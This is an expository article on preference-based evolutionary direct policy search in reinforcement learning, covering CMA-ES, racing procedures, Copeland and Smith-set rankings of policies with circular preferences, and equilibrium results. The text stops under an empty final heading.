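# Preference-based direct policy search: choosing policies by races and pairwise comparisons

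## What problem was the method meant to solve, and what did it build on?

Preference-based direct policy search is a way of finding good behaviour for a computer program that has to act over many steps, when nobody can score its performance numerically. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Róbert Busa-Fekete, Balázs Szörényi, Paul Weng, Weiwei Cheng and Eyke Hüllermeier published a method of this kind in 2013 and 2014. It generates several candidate behaviours, runs each several times, compares the runs in pairs and builds the next round of candidates around those that beat the most others. The only feedback it needs is which of two runs went better, and the answer can be "neither". Most of the procedure came from an older method that did use numerical scores.

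### Policies, trajectories and returns

A reinforcement learning problem has states, actions and a rule, usually involving chance, for how each action changes the state. In a standard teaching example, a car at the bottom of a valley has a weak engine and must rock back and forth to get up the hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the actions are a push forward, a push backward or no push.

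A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. One run of a policy from start to finish is a rollout, and the record of states and actions in that run is a trajectory (the papers by Busa-Fekete and his co-authors say "history"):

h = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, aₙ, sₙ)

Conventional reinforcement learning adds a reward function r, which attaches a number to each action taken in each state. The sum of these numbers along a trajectory is its return:

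V(h) = r(s₀, a₁) + r(s₁, a₂) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

In the car problem every time step costs one point, so a return of −80 means that the car needed 80 steps.

Two rollouts of the same policy seldom have the same return. The starting state varies, the transitions and rewards can be random, and the policy may receive only noisy measurements of the state. Each policy therefore produces a probability distribution over trajectories, and its quality is usually measured by the expected return, which is the average return over that distribution. This average can only be estimated from a finite number of rollouts, so a major practical problem is deciding how many to run for each policy.

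Many reinforcement learning methods first learn a value function, which predicts the future reward from each state or from each action in a state, and then derive the policy from it. Direct policy search instead fixes the form of the policy in advance and looks for good values of its parameters, written θ, by trying them out. In the simplest, linear form, the action is a weighted sum of the state's measurements, and θ contains the weights. Finding a policy then becomes an ordinary optimisation problem over θ.

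### When nobody can set the reward

All of this assumes that somebody has written down the reward function r. Sometimes the task supplies the numbers. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, mention passengers' waiting times when a program learns to control lifts, and the distance covered when a robot learns to walk. In other tasks the designer has to invent them. The designers of a simulated cancer treatment set the reward for a patient's death at −60, and it is hard to imagine any justification for that figure. Even in football, where a corner is clearly worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, it is hard to say by how much. Chess annotators have long compared positions without such numbers. They mark positions as better for White or as giving White the upper hand, and every reader knows which of the two White would prefer, though neither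 symbol stands for a percentage of games won.

Fürnkranz and colleagues explain why policies are harder to compare without numerical rewards. Conventional reinforcement learning simplifies the comparison by mapping each trajectory to a number, its return, and then mapping each policy's distribution of returns to its mean. Any two policies can then be compared by their means. Qualitative feedback does not provide a mapping to numbers, and trajectories may be only partially ordered. If one run is better than another on one goal and worse on a second, it can be reasonable to call the two runs incomparable. One must then compare distributions over trajectories directly, and there is no single obvious way to do so.

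Researchers tried three ways around this in the early 2010s. The first trains a model to predict how the actions available in any state rank from most to least promising. To get training data, the program tries two different actions from the same state, follows its current policy from there on, and compares the two resulting trajectories. The second fits a numerical utility to trajectories so that it agrees with the comparisons, then searches for policies with high utility. The third compares whole policies through samples of their trajectories, without assigning a number to any trajectory.

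In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey of the field from 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz divided methods mainly into those that give each policy a value and those that only define a relation between policies. Most methods were value-based even then. Wirth and Fürnkranz counted action ranking as value-based because a comparison of two actions serves as a sample of their relative value. They noted that action ranking needs a great many comparisons, since each one gives information about only one pair of actions in one state. They listed the search by Busa-Fekete and his co-authors among the relational methods.

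The choice between the two camps was partly a matter of principle. ECML/PKDD's *Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Feedback* (2013), the programme of a workshop that Hüllermeier and Johannes Fürnkranz opened, described the assumption of a hidden numerical reward as already quite restrictive, because it imposes an order on every pair of trajectories. It also acknowledged that dropping the assumption removes properties on which the standard algorithms depend. Direct policy search is attractive because it never used those algorithms.

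### The group and its papers

Busa-Fekete, Cheng and Hüllermeier worked at the University of Marburg in Germany, Szörényi at the French research institute INRIA in Lille, and Weng at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris. Busa-Fekete and Szörényi also belonged to an artificial intelligence research group in Szeged, Hungary.

Three publications describe the method. *Top-k Selection based on Adaptive Sampling of Noisy Preferences* (Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2013), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Atlanta in June 2013, introduced the selection procedure. It treats the general problem of picking the best few options from noisy pairwise comparisons, and mentions a preference-based version of policy search only at the end, as an application under way. *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2013) set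 out the whole method in eight pages. It was presented on 23 September 2013 at the workshop just mentioned, part of the European machine learning conference ECML/PKDD in Prague. The full article, *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014), appeared online on 2 July 2014, but the journal *Machine Learning* had received it on 3 March 2013, so some version of it was finished before the other two papers were presented.

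Readers may see the work credited to another university. Hüllermeier held a chair at Marburg from 2007 and moved to Paderborn in 2014, according to Paderborn University's *Prof. Dr. Eyke Hüllermeier*. The journal article lists his address as Marburg, but *PAC Rank Elicitation through Adaptive Sampling of Stochastic Pairwise Preferences*, a follow-up from the same year by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and Hüllermeier, lists it as Paderborn.

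### A search that breeds policies

Verena Heidrich-Meisner and Christian Igel, at the Ruhr University in Bochum, introduced the older method in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2009). They combined an existing search procedure for proposing policies with an existing statistical procedure for deciding how thoroughly to test them. Busa-Fekete and his co-authors call the combination evolutionary direct policy search, or EDPS.

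The search procedure is an evolution strategy. It samples a group of candidates, keeps the best few, and samples the next group around them; each cycle is called a generation. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel used a refined version, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). CMA-ES maintains a mean m, which is its current best guess at the policy parameters; a step size σ, which sets how far from the mean it samples; and a covariance matrix C, which sets the shape of the distribution it samples from.

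1. Draw λ candidate policies from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C.
2. Test the candidates and put them in order, best first.
3. Keep the best μ and set the new mean to their weighted average. The weight of the candidate in place i is proportional to ln(μ + 1) − ln(i).
4. Adjust σ and C in the light of the steps that led to the survivors.

With three survivors, the third step gives the best one a weight of about 59 percent in the new mean, the next 29 percent and the last 12 percent.

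CMA-ES adjusts the step size σ using a fading sum of the mean's recent moves, scaled so that the shape of the cloud does not matter. If successive moves point the same way, the sum grows longer than it would under random selection, and σ goes up so that the search takes larger steps. If the moves cancel each other, σ goes down. The covariance matrix starts as the identity, which gives a round cloud. Each update stretches the cloud along the fading sum of recent moves and along the individual steps that produced this generation's survivors. If raising one parameter only helps when another goes down, the cloud gradually becomes a thin ellipse along that diagonal. The change is slow by design, and for a policy with 16 parameters, each update replaces less than one percent of the old matrix.

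Heidrich-Meisner and Igel stress that little of this needs tuning. The learning rates are fixed formulas, and the default numbers of candidates (λ) and survivors (μ) grow slowly with the number of parameters d. λ is 4 plus the whole part of 3 ln d (and at least 5), and μ is half of λ. For example, two parameters give six candidates and three survivors, and 16 parameters give twelve candidates and six survivors. Apart from the testing of candidates, only the initial step size depends on the problem.

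In *Neuroevolution strategies for episodic reinforcement learning*, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009) hypothesized that the decisive advantage of evolution over following the gradient of the expected return is its use of rankings. A gradient method needs estimates of how much better one policy is than another, and under their hypothesis noise corrupts those estimates sooner than it corrupts the ranking. They supported this with experiments on linear policies.

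Evolution strategies can also have an advantage when there is no noise. In *Evolution Strategies for Direct Policy Search*, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel tested methods on balancing two poles of different length on one moving cart, always from the same starting position and with no randomness. Each method had 10,000 rollouts per trial and 500 trials per setting. CMA-ES succeeded in 141 to 245 of the 500 trials, depending on the initial step size. The natural actor-critic, a leading gradient method of the time, succeeded once at one setting, twice at another, and never at the rest. Plots of the return around a good solution showed plateaus and many separate peaks, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The gradient method learned quickly when it started close to the solution. CMA-ES was not far ahead of random search, which succeeded in up to 191 trials when it drew parameters from a well-chosen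 interval. These results suggest that evolution strategies are more robust to plateaus and multiple peaks than gradient methods, but the evidence from this task is modest.

### Racing for rollouts

The second step of the cycle, ranking the candidates, can require many rollouts. With too few per policy, the ranking is mostly due to chance, and with too many, most of them only confirm that bad policies are bad. The right number also varies, because a few runs are enough to identify a hopeless policy, while comparing two good ones late in the search may take dozens.

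Heidrich-Meisner and Igel made the decision with a race, a method that Oded Maron and Andrew Moore had introduced in the 1990s for choosing among statistical models. A race samples candidates only until the best few are identified with a set level of confidence. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel's race is value-based because it ranks candidates by their average return.

It needs a statement of how far an average over t rollouts can lie from the true expected return. Suppose that all returns fall in a known range of width R, and that one accepts a probability δ of being wrong. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the margin

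c = R · √( ln(2/δ) / (2t) )

which shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts and ignores how much the returns actually vary. The empirical Bernstein bound takes the observed standard deviation s into account:

c = s · √( 2 ln(3/δ) / t ) + 3R · ln(3/δ) / t

Here the range R appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/t. If a policy's returns vary little compared with their possible range, this margin eventually becomes the smaller of the two.

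The race starts with one rollout of every candidate, all of them undecided. In each round it runs every undecided candidate once more, recomputes its average, and draws an interval of c on either side. The intervals never widen, because the procedure keeps the highest lower end and the lowest upper end found so far. If the aim is to keep two policies out of six, a policy is selected once the lower end of its interval lies above the upper ends of four others, and discarded once its upper end lies below the lower ends of two others. Selected and discarded policies get no further rollouts, so the remaining rollouts go to the candidates around the borderline.

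Because a race checks many intervals, each must hold with higher confidence than the race as a whole. The procedure therefore divides δ by the largest number of intervals the race could compute in total, including those already computed. This number starts as the number of candidates times the maximum number of rounds, and falls as candidates drop out. With this correction, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the race selects is among the true best μ.

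Each race has a limit on the number of rounds, which starts at three and changes from one generation to the next. If a race ends without μ clear winners, the search fills the remaining places with the candidates that have the best averages so far and multiplies the limit by 1.5 for the next generation, up to a fixed ceiling. If the race finds its winners in time, the search divides the limit by 1.5. A lower limit also narrows the margins, because fewer possible intervals require a smaller correction.

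The proof does not cover the places filled by best average, which were probably common. With six candidates, δ = 0.05 and the Hoeffding margin, no two intervals can separate until each policy has had about 17 rollouts, because the margin exceeds half the range of possible returns. The limit on rollouts per policy starts at three and does not reach that number until the sixth generation. Even after 50 rollouts, the maximum in most of the experiments, averages must differ by about 60 percent of the whole range for the race to make its first decision. Early in the search, therefore, the procedure saves rollouts mainly because the limit is low, and racing itself contributes when some candidates are far worse than others.

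### The car and the swimmer

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel tested the combination on two tasks, each in two versions. In the first task, the car in the valley started from a random position and velocity, and in the harder version the policy received these values with random noise added. A trial counted as a success if the final policy brought the car to the hilltop in under 100 steps on average, or under 120 with noise. The second task used a swimmer, a chain of three or four segments that floats on a liquid and moves by applying torques at its joints. The reward was the swimmer's speed in a set direction, and success meant covering at least one and a half body lengths in 20 simulated seconds. The car policy had two parameters, the three-segment swimmer's policy had 16, and the four-segment swimmer's had 30.

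The comparison methods were CMA-ES with a fixed number of rollouts per policy, the natural actor-critic, and random guessing of parameters. All of them searched the same class of linear policies. The researchers ran every method over a grid of settings. The learning curves show the median for each method's best setting, over 500 trials on the car and 20 on the swimmer.

On those curves, the racing methods learned faster than fixed-rollout CMA-ES on both cars and on the three-segment swimmer. Their advantage was clearest on the noisy car, where they did better than every other method. On the car without noise, the natural actor-critic did exceptionally well. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel attribute this to a lucky set-up, because all policies started with their parameters at zero, which is close to an optimum for this task.

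They also counted how many settings of each method worked reliably, which says more about what a user without time for tuning could expect.

| Task | Share of trials that must succeed | Hoeffding race | Bernstein race | CMA-ES, fixed rollouts | Natural actor-critic | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | over 80% | 9 of 9 settings | 9 of 9 | 18 of 32 | 60 of 96 | 7 of 28 |
| Car with noise | over 80% | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 28 |
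| Swimmer, 3 segments | over 50% | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 11 of 12 | none | none |
| Swimmer, 4 segments | over 50% | none | none | 5 of 12 | none | none |

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel concluded that races made learning faster and more robust. The car results partly support this, but the two methods were not tested on equal grids of settings. The races were tested with three initial step sizes, while fixed-rollout CMA-ES was tested with eight on the plain car, some of them extreme, and with as few as one rollout per policy. The swimmer results are evidence against the conclusion. With three segments, plain CMA-ES worked at nearly all its settings, while the races worked at five or six of nine. With four segments, the races failed altogether after a promising start.

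Heidrich-Meisner and Igel thought the problem probably arose because the limit of 50 rollouts per policy was too high. With that limit, a generation of 14 candidates can use 700 of the 5,000 rollouts shown in the learning curves for one update of the mean. A further run with limits of 25, 50 and 100 confirmed that the choice matters. This is awkward because the scheme was meant to spare the user from choosing a sample size, and the user must now choose a maximum number of rollouts instead.

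Two further results from the noisy car task fit the arithmetic above. In the individual trials they plotted, the limit started low, rose during the search, and was at its maximum for most of the fine-tuning. They also varied δ from 0.001 to 0.5, and learning was faster when the races required less confidence. Early progress does not require certainty about which policies are best, because a later generation can correct a wrong pick.

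It remained unclear which bound is better. The Hoeffding race did better on the car, and the Bernstein race did better on the swimmer. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel attributed this to the spread of returns, which was large on the car and small on the swimmer, making the Bernstein margin tighter on the swimmer. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own formula. At every confidence level they tested, one term of the Bernstein margin, 3R · ln(3/δ)/t, is larger than the whole Hoeffding margin until the number of rollouts t reaches about 70 or more, and no policy in the main comparison had more than 50 rollouts. Some of the gap on the three-segment swimmer may also be due to the initial step size, which was 50 for the plotted Bernstein curve and 1 for the Hoeffding curve.

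### Only the order matters

None of the four steps of CMA-ES uses the returns directly. The new mean, step size and covariance matrix depend on which candidates survived and in what order. If three survivors have average returns of 90, 80 and 10, they receive weights of 59, 29 and 12 percent, and they would receive the same weights with averages of 3, 2 and 1. In EDPS, only the race uses the returns, and it uses them to produce the ranking.

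Busa-Fekete and colleagues made this observation in the workshop paper. They reasoned that if a race could rank the candidates without returns, the evolution strategy could run unchanged, without a reward function. They therefore replaced the value-based race with a preference-based race (PBR), which ranks policies only by pairwise comparisons of their trajectories. The resulting method is preference-based evolutionary direct policy search (PB-EDPS).

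## How can policies be ranked when preferences between them run in a circle?

The evolution strategy needs a ranking of policies, but the judge in a preference-based race only ever compares two particular runs. Since every policy can produce many different trajectories, some rule has to turn judgments about trajectories into judgments about policies. In the workshop paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this step "lifting" the preference. Their rule is to count wins. Draw one random trajectory from policy X and one from policy Y, and write X ≻ Y if the judge prefers the one from X. Then X beats Y if

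P(X ≻ Y) > P(Y ≻ X)

The two probabilities need not add up to one, because the judge may find the trajectories equally good or incomparable. The win probability, written w here, gives each side half a point in such cases:

w(X, Y) = P(X ≻ Y) + ½ · P(the judge prefers neither)

w(X, Y) and w(Y, X) now add up to one, and X beats Y exactly when w(X, Y) is above one half. The half points never change the winner, since both sides get the same number of them, but they pull the win probability towards one half. If the judge prefers X in 6 percent of pairs, prefers Y in 4 percent and cannot decide in the other 90, then w(X, Y) is 0.51. X beats Y, but it would take a large number of comparisons to detect the difference.

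For two policies this rule is enough. With three or more, it may not produce a ranking at all.

### Three policies in a circle

Suppose three policies each have three equally likely outcomes, and the judge always prefers the outcome with the higher quality number. The numbers only show the order of the outcomes, and the judge never reports them.

| Policy | Possible outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
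| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A run of A and a run of B have nine equally likely pairs of outcomes. A wins in five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, and its 9 beats all three of B's outcomes. B wins five of its nine pairings with C, because its 6 beats C's 3 and 5, and its 8 beats all three of C's outcomes. C wins five of its nine pairings with A, because its 3 beats A's 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat A's 2 and 4. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

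The judge's 27 judgments are consistent, since they all fit a single scale from 1 to 9. The circle appears only when one counts wins between policies. A has one unbeatable outcome and two weak ones. It beats B, which has one very weak outcome, but loses to C, whose middling outcomes usually beat A's weak ones.

The three sets of numbers come from the rows of a magic square. *A Treatise on Sucker's Bets* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2017) presents them as three decks of cards, an example from the mathematics writer Martin Gardner. The hustler lets the "sucker" choose a deck first, then picks the deck that beats it.

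### How strong and how common circles are

Steinhaus and Trybuła showed in 1959 that three independent random quantities can beat one another in a circle, according to *Intransitive Dice* (Morrison, 2013). Bradley Efron's set of four dice, which Gardner made famous in 1970, has a win probability of 2/3 at every step, and no circle of four can have a higher probability at its weakest step. Longer circles can be somewhat stronger, but *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (2020) gives 3/4 as the limit that the weakest step approaches as the circle grows.

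*Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio and the Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristics Curve* (2023) gives a test for circles of three. If w(X, Y) times w(Y, Z) is at least one half, Z cannot beat X, so two wins at 71 percent each rule out a circle. In the example above, the product is only 25/81, or about 0.31.

The same paper lists cases in which circles cannot arise. One is when all the outcome distributions are symmetric, as normal and uniform distributions are. If the outcomes of X and Y are each symmetric around a midpoint, their difference is symmetric around the difference of the midpoints, so the policy with the higher midpoint wins more often. The midpoint is also the average (if there is one), so counting wins and comparing average returns give the same order. Circles also cannot arise when all the policies have the same distribution of outcomes, shifted up or down.

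Preferences can therefore run in a circle only if the policies' distributions differ in shape and at least one is lopsided. This can easily happen. A controller that usually does well but occasionally crashes has a lopsided distribution, and so does one that usually fails but occasionally succeeds.

It is harder to say how often circles occur. Ekhad and Zeilberger found that five of the 280 ways to split the numbers 1 to 9 into three groups of three form a circle, or 1.8 percent. With eleven numbers in each group, their counts imply a share of about 0.7 percent. Circles are probably more common in policy search. A random split often gives one group most of the high numbers, whereas an evolution strategy samples its candidates from a single distribution, so many of them are about equally good. Busa-Fekete and colleagues did not report how often circles occurred in their experiments.

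### Condorcet winners, the Smith set and Copeland scores

Voting theorists have long faced the same problem, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every voter has a consistent ranking. In the journal article, Busa-Fekete and colleagues borrow three ideas from voting theory. These are easier to see with a fourth policy, D, whose outcomes are 0, 0 and 10. D wins when its outcome is 10 and loses otherwise, so each of the other policies beats it with probability 2/3.

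| Policy | Beats | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | 2 |
| B | C, D | 2 |
| C | A, D | 2 |
| D | none | 0 |

A Condorcet winner is a policy that beats or ties every other policy. This group has none, since A, B and C each lose once.

The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside it. Here it consists of A, B and C. No smaller group qualifies, because at least one of its members loses to a policy outside it. For example, A and B together fail because C beats A.

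The Copeland score of a policy is the number of other policies it beats. Because these scores are numbers, they always produce a ranking, possibly with ties, even when the preferences run in a circle. The preference-based race searches for the policies with the highest Copeland scores.

This choice is justified because every member of the Smith set has a higher Copeland score than every non-member, a proposition that Busa-Fekete and colleagues take from a 1997 work by Laslier. To prove this, suppose there are K policies, m of them in the Smith set.

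1. Each member beats all K − m policies outside the set, so its score is at least K − m.
2. A policy outside the set loses to all m members and cannot beat itself. That leaves at most K − m − 1 policies it could beat.
3. The lowest possible score of a member is therefore higher than the highest possible score of a non-member.

In the example, K is 4 and m is 3, so members must score at least 1 and D can score at most 0.

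Ranking by Copeland score keeps the whole Smith set if the search keeps at least that many policies, and otherwise keeps only members of the set. The proposition does not determine the order within the set, but CMA-ES depends on that order because it gives higher-ranked survivors more weight. A, B and C have equal scores, so the program will order them arbitrarily and move the search in a direction that no preference supports.

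The article adds that a Condorcet winner, if one exists, is the only member of the Smith set and comes first in the Copeland ranking. This is true only when the winner has no exact ties, but the article's definition allows them. Suppose a policy U chooses A, B or C at random before each rollout, so that its outcomes are the numbers 1 to 9, all equally likely. U ties with each of A, B and C at exactly one half. Among these four policies, U is the only Condorcet winner by the article's definition, but its Copeland score is 0 while each of the others scores 1. Exact ties are unlikely between policies that a search draws at random, so this probably made little difference in practice.

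### Two rankings that take margins into account

The Copeland score counts a win at 51 percent the same as a win at 99 percent. In the ICML paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues also used two rankings that depend on the margin.

The sum of expectations is the average win probability of a policy against the K − 1 others:

SE(i) = ( Σ w(i, k) ) / (K − 1), summed over all k other than i

Voting theorists call this the Borda ranking. In the group of four above, A, B and C each have a value of 5/9 and D has 1/3. The same ranking results from pooling all the policies' trajectories, ordering them from worst to best, and comparing the policies by the average position of their trajectories. In the group of just A, B and C, the positions are the quality numbers 1 to 9, so the three policies tie because their averages are equal. The sum of expectations therefore does assign a number to each trajectory,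 but that number depends on which policies are being compared.

The random walk ranking follows the idea of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Imagine a marker that jumps from policy to policy. From policy i it moves to policy j with probability

w(j, i) / Σ w(k, i), summed over all k other than i

so it tends to move to policies that do well against the current one. Policies are then ranked by the share of time the marker spends on them in the long run. Under this ranking, a win against a strong opponent is worth more than a win against a weak one, because the marker visits the strong opponent more often and has more chances to jump from there. In the group of four, the marker spends about 27 percent of its time on each of A, B and C and 20 percent on D. (The ICML paper and a later survey print this formula with the indices in different orders; the version here is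 the one that rewards winning.)

Because the sum of expectations takes margins into account, it can rank a policy outside the Smith set above every policy in it. For example, a risky policy might get the best possible outcome in 51 percent of runs and the worst possible in the rest, and be compared with two steady policies, one of which always does better than the other. The risky policy beats both steady policies 51 percent of the time, so it is the Condorcet winner and the only member of the Smith set. Its average score is 0.51. The better steady policy scores 0.49 against the risky policy and 1 against the weaker steady one, which averages 0.745, so it ranks first. Many people would prefer the better steady policy, which suggests that membership of the Smith set is a questionable standard when policies are risky.

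### Eight football teams

The ICML paper shows how far the three rankings can differ on real data. Busa-Fekete and colleagues collected the results of ten seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league, and kept the eight teams that played in every season from 2002 to 2012. Each pair of teams met 20 times, and a team's win probability against another is its share of wins in those matches, with a draw counted as half a win. The table also lists each team's total points, scored the same way.

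| Team | Wins | Losses | Draws | Points out of 140 | Copeland rank | Sum of expectations rank | Random walk rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern München | 77 | 33 | 30 | 92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Borussia Dortmund | 56 | 49 | 35 | 73.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Bayer Leverkusen | 55 | 49 | 36 | 73 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| VfB Stuttgart | 55 | 53 | 32 | 71 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Schalke 04 | 54 | 47 | 39 | 73.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
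| Werder Bremen | 52 | 51 | 37 | 70.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| VfL Wolfsburg | 44 | 66 | 30 | 59 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hannover 96 | 30 | 75 | 35 | 47.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All three rankings put Munich first and have the same bottom three, but they differ in places two to five. The task in the experiment was to find the best three teams. Copeland selects Munich, Stuttgart and Dortmund. The sum of expectations replaces Stuttgart with Schalke, and the random walk selects Munich, Leverkusen and Schalke.

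The rankings agree wherever the differences are large and disagree only about teams that ten years of results barely separate. Since all pairs met equally often, the sum of expectations is the points divided by 140. The four teams in dispute are within 2.5 points of each other, and Dortmund and Schalke are exactly level. Stuttgart comes second on Copeland and fifth on points, presumably because it came out narrowly ahead of several opponents and lost more heavily to others.

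### Near copies change the result

A policy's Copeland score depends on which other policies are in the group. Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledge this but do not examine how it affects a search that replaces its candidates in every generation.

Suppose again that A, B and C each have a score of 1, and that the search keeps two policies. If we add a slightly worse copy of A, with the outcomes 1.9, 3.9 and 8.9, the copy beats B and loses to C, as A does, and also loses to A. A and C now have two wins each and B still has one, so the search keeps A and C and drops B. If we add a slightly worse copy of B instead, A and B have two wins each and the search drops C, although A, B and C themselves are the same in both cases. Ranking by the sum of expectations also drops B in the first case and C in the second.

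An evolution strategy tends to produce near copies because it samples all its candidates around one mean. Which policies survive may therefore depend partly on where the samples happened to be densest, and the choice may change from one generation to the next even if the quality of the policies does not. It is not yet known how much harm this does. A later generation can correct a wrong pick, and this particular reversal can happen only when the preferences run in a circle.

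The example also shows that the Smith set can include a worse copy of another member. The worse copy of A belongs to the set because it beats B, which beats C, which beats A, so no smaller group of policies beats every policy outside it. The article's abstract nevertheless describes the set's members as optimal policies.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A rule that ranks the winner above the loser when only two policies compete will put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Any ranking of all three must contradict at least one of these results, so the order of at least one pair depends on whether the third policy is in the group. Ranking by average return avoids this problem because a policy's average doesn't depend on which other policies are being ranked.

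Close contests can also make a ranking unstable. In *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey on finding good options when each trial shows only which of two won, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out that when a win probability is close to one half, a minimal change in it can strongly affect the Copeland order. A follow-up to the race by the same group therefore treated contests with small margins as too close to call. It gave each option a range instead of a single score. The lower end counted only the clear wins, and the upper end added the contests that were too close to call. With a margin of 0.06, for example, the contests between A, B and C would all be too close to call, and the three would share the same range above D.

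Busa-Fekete and colleagues write in the journal article that the Copeland score is not necessarily the best choice, and that voting and decision theory offer many alternatives. Some of these would help. The survey describes the uncovered set, which leaves out any option that another option covers, meaning that the other option beats both it and everything it beats. A covers its own worse copy, so the copy drops out, and A, B and C remain. The survey also lists the Banks set, which comes from the largest subgroups without circles, and the von Neumann winner, which is a random mixture of options. The published experiments with policy search used only the Copeland ranking.

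### Wins do not measure how much is at stake

Another objection to win probability is that it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose that outcomes do have meaningful numerical values, and that one policy yields 2 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise, while another always yields 1. The risky policy beats the safe one because it wins 60 percent of the comparisons, although its average is −38.8. Win probability can also undervalue a policy with a high average. If the best outcome of policy D above rises from 10 to 1,000, its average rises from about 3 to 333, but it loses to A, B and C as often as before.

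Changing the voting rule does not help here, because Copeland scores, the sum of expectations, the random walk and the uncovered set all start from win probabilities, which do not record the size of the difference. With only two policies, all of these except the random walk favour the one that wins more often. The random walk ranks the two equal, because the marker can only jump back and forth between them.

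This matters in the settings the method was meant for. Busa-Fekete and colleagues' comparison rule for simulated cancer patients always ranks a run in which the patient survives above one in which the patient dies. Yet even with survival put first in every comparison, a treatment that kills 40 patients in 100 and leaves the other 60 slightly healthier would rank above a treatment from which nobody dies, because it would win with probability 0.6.

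Ranking policies by their averages is open to a serious objection. If a judge can only say which outcome is better, any set of numbers in the right order describes the judgments equally well, but the averages depend on which set one picks. With the quality numbers 1 to 9, policies A, B and C have equal averages. Squaring the numbers puts C last, and taking their square roots puts C first, while the win probabilities stay the same. Anyone who ranks policies by their averages therefore has to defend one scale against the others, and the −60 for a patient's death shows how weak that defence can be.

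The argument is strongest when the judge knows nothing beyond the order, but people often know more. A doctor who cannot put a number on a death may still be certain that it is far worse than a few weeks of nausea. In a preference-based race the doctor cannot report this, because each comparison has only three answers: the first run is better, the second is better, or neither is.

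## Does a best policy exist when preferences are circular?

None of the policies A, B and C beats or ties both of the others. A search over parameters chooses among infinitely many policies, and if none of them is best, it is unclear what the search should converge to. Busa-Fekete and colleagues address this with two propositions in the journal article. The first gives conditions under which a best policy exists if one may choose between policies at random, and the second gives conditions under which a single fixed policy is best.

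### Choosing between policies at random

Imagine a game in which two players each pick a policy without seeing the other's choice. Each policy produces one trajectory, and the judge compares the two. A player who picks X against Y receives

u(X, Y) = P(X ≻ Y) − P(Y ≻ X)

One player's gain is the other's loss, and both can choose from the same policies, so this is a symmetric zero-sum game. Players may also choose policies at random, with any probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Neither player can guarantee a positive average payoff, because the opponent could use the same strategy, making the average payoff zero. The payoff at equilibrium is therefore zero, and no policy beats the equilibrium strategy on average. This makes the strategy a Condorcet winner, even if no single policy is one.

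For A, B and C, the equilibrium strategy is policy U from the previous section, which picks each a third of the time and ties with all of them. Against A, for example, U wins with probability 1/2 when it picks A, 4/9 when it picks B and 5/9 when it picks C, which average to 1/2.

The weights are equal only because the three contests are equally close. In a circle of three, each policy's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beat B by 30 percentage points, B beat C by 20 and C beat A by 10, the weights would be 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C.

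Busa-Fekete and his co-authors credit the result for finite problems to a 1961 work by Germain Kreweras. Their Proposition 4 extends the result to policies with continuous parameters. The randomised policy draws its parameters only once, before the rollout.

### What the first proposition assumes

In the published article, the proposition has five conditions:

- The states are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
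- The probability of each transition changes continuously with the action.
- The action that a policy takes in a given state changes continuously with its parameters.
- The parameters come from a closed and bounded set.
- Preferences depend only on the states in a trajectory and ignore the actions.

Together these make the payoff a continuous function of both players' parameters. A theorem by Glicksberg then guarantees an equilibrium in random strategies.

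The preprint's version of the proposition was false. It lacked the first and last conditions and relied on a stricter form of continuity instead. Suppose a policy only sets a dose between 0 and 1, and the dose has no effect on the state. The judge prefers the higher of two doses, except that a dose of exactly 1 is worse than any other. This example meets all the preprint's conditions, and the preferences are not circular, but no dose is best because any dose below 1 loses to a slightly higher one. No mixture of doses is best either, because a dose close enough to 1 beats almost everything that a given mixture would pick. The published version rules out the example because the judge looks at actions.

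The published proposition does not cover the simulated cancer treatment used to test the method, because the treatment's states, tumour size and toxicity, vary continuously and are therefore not countable. The task may still have a best mixture, since the proposition's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The conditions also matter less in practice than they seem to. A computer stores parameters to a limited number of digits, so it can represent only finitely many policies, and the result for finitely many policies needs none of the five conditions.

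A bigger limitation is that PB-EDPS does not search for the mixture. Each candidate is a single policy, and the search moves towards a weighted average of the survivors' parameters. Averaging the parameters of A, B and C gives a fourth policy with its own behaviour, possibly worse than all three, rather than one that acts like each of them a third of the time. Even if someone entered the mixture in the race, its ties with A, B and C would add nothing to its Copeland score.

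### When a single policy is enough

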